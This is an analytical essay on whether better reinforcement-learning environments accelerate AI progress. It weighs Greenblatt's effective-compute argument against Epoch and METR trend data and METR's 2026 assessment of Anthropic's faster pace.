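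O'Neill also compared AI with Moore's law, the long, smooth growth in the number of transistors on a chip, which depended on a series of separate inventions. But he concluded, more pessimistically than Greenblatt, that progress could stall if AI needs a fundamentally new method that today's models can't help invent.

A defender of the strong claim can reply that companies neglected environments until recently, so the trend can't include much improvement in them. Greenblatt answers that a company must take effort away from other work to put more into environments, and that the other work was probably nearly as useful. If a company moves 10% of its research budget to environments, and each of those dollars produces 1.3 times as much progress as it did before, total progress rises by 3%. The company's pace would double only if each of those dollars produced 11 times as much as a dollar spent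 elsewhere.

This answer assumes that companies can freely shift money to wherever it helps most. Environment builders told Barber and Denain that they struggle to expand without losing quality. Returns on good environments could therefore have stayed unusually high for years, and progress could speed up if that obstacle disappeared. Greenblatt accepts that progress would exceed the trend if companies had missed most of the value of good environments and those environments were much more useful than other work. He found little public evidence for this.

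He makes other concessions. He expects better environments to be a substantial driver of progress for a year or two, though probably not the most important one. He thinks RL and reasoning models probably did make progress in 2025 somewhat faster than the trend. He also counts one or two breakthroughs in about 20 years that clearly broke the trend: training neural networks at scale, beginning with AlexNet in 2012, and perhaps the scaling of pretraining that began with GPT-1.

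Two breakthroughs in 20 years imply roughly a 10% chance of another each year. Greenblatt is also open to a rate of one every seven years or one every 20 years, which would put the chance between about 5% and 13%. Only some future breakthroughs would concern environments. The two past breakthroughs aren't evidence for either side, since AlexNet combined graphics processors with a large collection of labeled images, and the GPT models combined growing compute with growing amounts of text.

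### How large an improvement would have to be

Greenblatt estimates that a fourfold gain in effective compute is worth only about half a year of progress. If a better method or dataset is equivalent to multiplying compute by m, this gives:

years of progress = 0.5 × log(m) / log(4)

| Gain in effective compute | Progress it is worth |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 3 months |
| 4 times | 6 months |
| 16 times | 1 year |
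| 64 times | 18 months |

The estimate is consistent with other figures. Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year. If better methods also cut the compute needed for a given result by two-thirds each year, effective compute grows 12-fold a year, and a fourfold gain equals nearly seven months of that growth.

A company that suddenly replaced its bad environments and gained a factor of four would therefore move half a year ahead, then continue at its old pace. To double its pace for a year, it would need a 16-fold gain on top of the usual one, and it would need another the next year to maintain that pace. Most arguments for the strong claim describe a single jump, which is more plausible than a lasting change of pace.

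Greenblatt gave the fourfold figure in response to a different argument, that companies are botching their training runs and will progress quickly once they fix them. He doubted that fixing the runs could be worth more than a factor of four, because a company could always train at a quarter of the scale until it had solved its problems. That limit doesn't apply to environments, because a loophole in a grader is still there in a smaller run.

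Effective compute is also an awkward unit here because it can make a small improvement look enormous. If a model is close to its ceiling on the old tasks, almost no amount of further training on them will match what it gains from new ones, even if its scores hardly change. The stalled model that Zeng and colleagues trained on 400 new environments gained only about three points.

Greenblatt applied his reasoning to one advance in grading. In 2025, OpenAI reached a gold-medal score on the International Mathematical Olympiad, reportedly with a new way of verifying answers, and some people expected the method to speed up progress in general. He guessed that it was worth less than three months of progress in software engineering, which by his conversion is less than a doubling of effective compute. He doubted that better checking of written proofs would much improve the checking of software. Google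 DeepMind did about as well, probably without the same method.

### What would count against Greenblatt's argument

The weakness of Greenblatt's argument is that it predicts the pace of progress without identifying the cause. If progress stays on trend, he can count better environments among the advances that kept it there, but compute alone could have produced the same trend. After the fact, almost any advance that doesn't visibly change the trend's slope is consistent with the argument.

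Testing the claim that better environments don't speed up overall progress requires fixing the baseline in advance. Progress well above the 2025 rate for a year or more would count against the claim if it followed a large improvement in environments and if neither compute nor AI's own help with research had begun to grow faster. The pattern across fields would also matter. If computer use improved rapidly after companies obtained accurate copies of office software, while coding and mathematics kept improving as before, environments would be the likely reason. If coding slowed at the same time, the companies might only have moved effort from coding to computer use.

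To test whether environments matter to the trend at all, a company would have to stop improving them while it kept adding compute. No leading developer has reported doing this.

### What the trend lines show

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, roughly 90% faster than before, which puts the earlier rate at about eight points a year. The change coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, so RL as a whole may well have caused the speedup.

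Greenblatt's post appeared shortly after GPT-5, which scored 150 in August 2025. According to Epoch AI's page *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 167 about 13 months later. That is a gain of 17 points, compared with about 16 at the earlier rate. A fourfold gain in effective compute from better environments would have added another seven or eight points to the 16.

The index therefore supports Greenblatt's prediction about the pace of the best public models. Better environments could still have produced a large gain that offset a slowdown elsewhere, for example from diminishing returns to compute.

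METR's time horizons at 50% success have changed more. The size of the change depends on the starting year:

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| METR's older estimate, from 2019 | About 7 months | 3.3 times |
| *Time Horizon 1.1*, from 2023 | 131 days | 7 times |
| *Time Horizon 1.1*, from 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

The post *METR Time Horizons* estimates that time horizons are growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once RL makes up a sizable share of compute spending. Like Ord's account of cheap early growth in RL, this explanation doesn't rely on better environments, and it fits the rise in time horizons just as well as one that does.

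METR's time horizons can no longer settle whether better environments speed up progress overall, because the best models have reached the limit of what METR can measure reliably. In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues describe the abilities that matter for AI research as improving quickly and becoming harder to measure.

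Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, also questions what such measurements capture, arguing that benchmarks favor clear-cut tasks that a machine can score. He cites internal OpenAI data on real research work, where the length of task that the company's systems completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart had implied. Most RL environments also need tasks that a machine can score, so better environments could raise benchmark results more than they raise the value of a model's everyday work.

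When asked in a conversation with Dwarkesh Patel why AI might not have transformed the world by 2036, Millidge described models that are superb at anything people put into a benchmark or an environment but can't carry that ability over to the real world. He considers this unlikely because he already sees RL generalize in practice.

Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, had risen from about 5% to 25% since the start of 2025, and that such gains had come largely without larger training runs. Some observers take progress in 2025 as evidence that compute has become less important. Better tasks and methods could explain the gains, but a developer could also have multiplied its RL compute, as OpenAI did for o3, without making the whole training run much larger.

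### Anthropic's faster pace since late 2025

The best evidence of an acceleration after Greenblatt wrote comes from a single company. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and in November 2026 published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic supplied benchmark scores for unreleased models and figures on training and compute, and METR interviewed about 15 employees.

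The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

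According to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems.) If METR's central estimate is right, he underestimated the speedup at Anthropic. That would not be enough to establish the strong claim, which is also about why progress speeds up.

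METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration. It attributes most of the acceleration to researchers' use of AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's estimate as about 80%, a number METR considers very uncertain. In informal polls, employees estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because making individuals faster doesn't speed up a whole company by the same factor.

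Compute may still have mattered a lot. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, whose author works at OpenAI, relays the objection that Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing even faster than its models' capabilities. But if compute grows by the same factor every year, it adds about the same amount to the score each year, so it can't explain why the score began to rise faster.

On METR's chart the recent trend is about 29 points a year, so the earlier one was about 15. If growth in compute supplied eight points a year throughout, the contribution from everything else tripled, from seven points a year to 21. The eight points are invented, but any constant contribution from compute means that the rest sped up by a larger factor than the total did.

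Better environments could explain part of the acceleration of late 2025, since METR thinks that causes other than AI assistance probably played a large part in it. The reports of Anthropic's $1 billion environment budget date from September 2025, just before the company's pace increased. But tasks ordered in September could hardly have improved models that came out that autumn. They are more likely to have helped models trained in 2026.

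Another possible explanation is that Anthropic may simply have got the benefit of large-scale RL a year after OpenAI, as the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short comments. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, but Anthropic's did not. Anthropic's pace roughly doubled in late 2025 and then, like OpenAI's, stayed fairly constant. Nobody attributed OpenAI's earlier acceleration to coding agents, because agents were not good enough at the time. This explanation fits a caveat from METR, reported by Infobae, that growth before late 2025 may have been unusually slow.

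Model size could also account for some of the change. Claude Mythos Preview belongs to a new family, larger than Anthropic's Opus models. *over eight months of progress in two analyzing the mythos* speculates that it took about 10²⁷ operations to train. That is close to the industry's long-run trend but may be above Anthropic's own, and if so, some of the jump would be temporary. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, had a model redraw METR's chart and found that a single jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fits the data well, but that a jump without a steeper slope does not.

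These explanations predict different things about the next year or two:

| Cause of the acceleration | What should happen next |
|---|---|
| AI tools help researchers | The pace keeps rising as the tools improve |
| Large-scale RL reached Anthropic late | The pace stays near its new level |
| Anthropic moved to larger models | The pace falls back until the next increase in size |
| Environments improved | Fields with new environments gain most |

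Several causes may have contributed, and they overlap. If engineers use Claude to build environments faster, METR's 80% includes some of the benefit of better environments. The AI tools also run on Anthropic's processors, so some of the benefit of AI assistance comes from compute.

METR probably saw data that would help separate these causes, since it had access to records of progress in RL and in data efficiency. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish explained that revealing exactly what drives the speedup would be commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. The most relevant evidence about the strong claim may therefore exist but not be public.

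According to the passages thezvi quotes from its report, METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in data, compute or algorithms over the next 12 months. METR was not confident of this, because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more.

### Whether better data is a kind of better algorithm

Millidge has argued that most of what people call algorithmic progress is progress in data. Measures based on effective compute can't show whether he is right, because they don't separate better data from better algorithms.

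But a forecaster who wants to know how capable models will be next year can still use the measured rate of progress, whatever its source. Millidge's argument even supports Greenblatt's premise, because if better data has driven progress for years, the trend already includes its effect.

The source of progress affects how it spreads and how long it lasts. A rival can copy a published training method for free, but has to buy or build environments. Greenblatt also expects that improvements in making training data will carry over to models several years later less well than other improvements will.

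Millidge himself shifted slightly toward expecting advanced AI later. He compares the current work to the era of expert systems, when programmers tried to write specialists' knowledge into software as explicit rules. Companies now pay specialists to record their reasoning and help build practice tasks, and Millidge takes the need for so much of this work as a sign that models still lack some essential ability to learn. Covering every skill this way would be slow and very expensive. But companies could keep finding valuable skills that models lack and adding them to the next round of training, which might transform much of the economy even if models never learned as efficiently as people. The speed of that change would depend on how well skills transferred to other tasks and how much of the work of building the environments models could take over.

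Separating the effects of data and methods requires training four models with the same compute: one with the old method and old data, one with only the method changed, one with only the data changed, and one with both changed. Suppose they score 40, 44, 50 and 60. If we add the new method first, it contributes four of the 20 points gained and the data contributes 16. If we add the new data first, each contributes ten. The data therefore accounts for between 50% and 80% of the gain, and further measurement can't narrow that range because part of the gain comes from using the two together.

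Published figures rarely allow even this much. Moonshot's efficiency figure for Kimi K3, for example, doesn't separate data from design and training methods.

Millidge also estimated in the September discussion, according to 张, that mid-training on synthetic reasoning takes a model about 80% of the way to its final state after RL. If he is right, comparing a model only before and after all its post-training would overstate the contribution of RL environments. Environments may still have contributed indirectly, through the records of earlier RL attempts in the mid-training text.

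In the same discussion, Millidge viewed more favorably the single bit of information that Ord considers such a handicap for RL. A model that learns by imitation has to match every token of an example, including many that don't matter, whereas the single bit depends only on whether the answer was right. O'Neill added that RL changes a model's weights only slightly, which helps preserve its general abilities but limits how much new knowledge RL can add.

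Millidge said that a base model eventually saturates if developers keep training it, and they then have to pretrain another. If so, better environments would postpone the next large expense on pretraining but not remove the need for it.

Schulman focused more on what limits the people and models doing the research. He told Dwarkesh Patel that a model may write far more code than a person without making a researcher 100 times as productive, because the work stalls wherever the model's judgment is weak. He expects people to keep deciding what a model should aim for even after AI does all the technical work, and he said post-training teams are large because people have to judge how a model should behave in many different situations. If he is right, developers could automate writing an environment's software long before they could automate deciding what its grader should reward.
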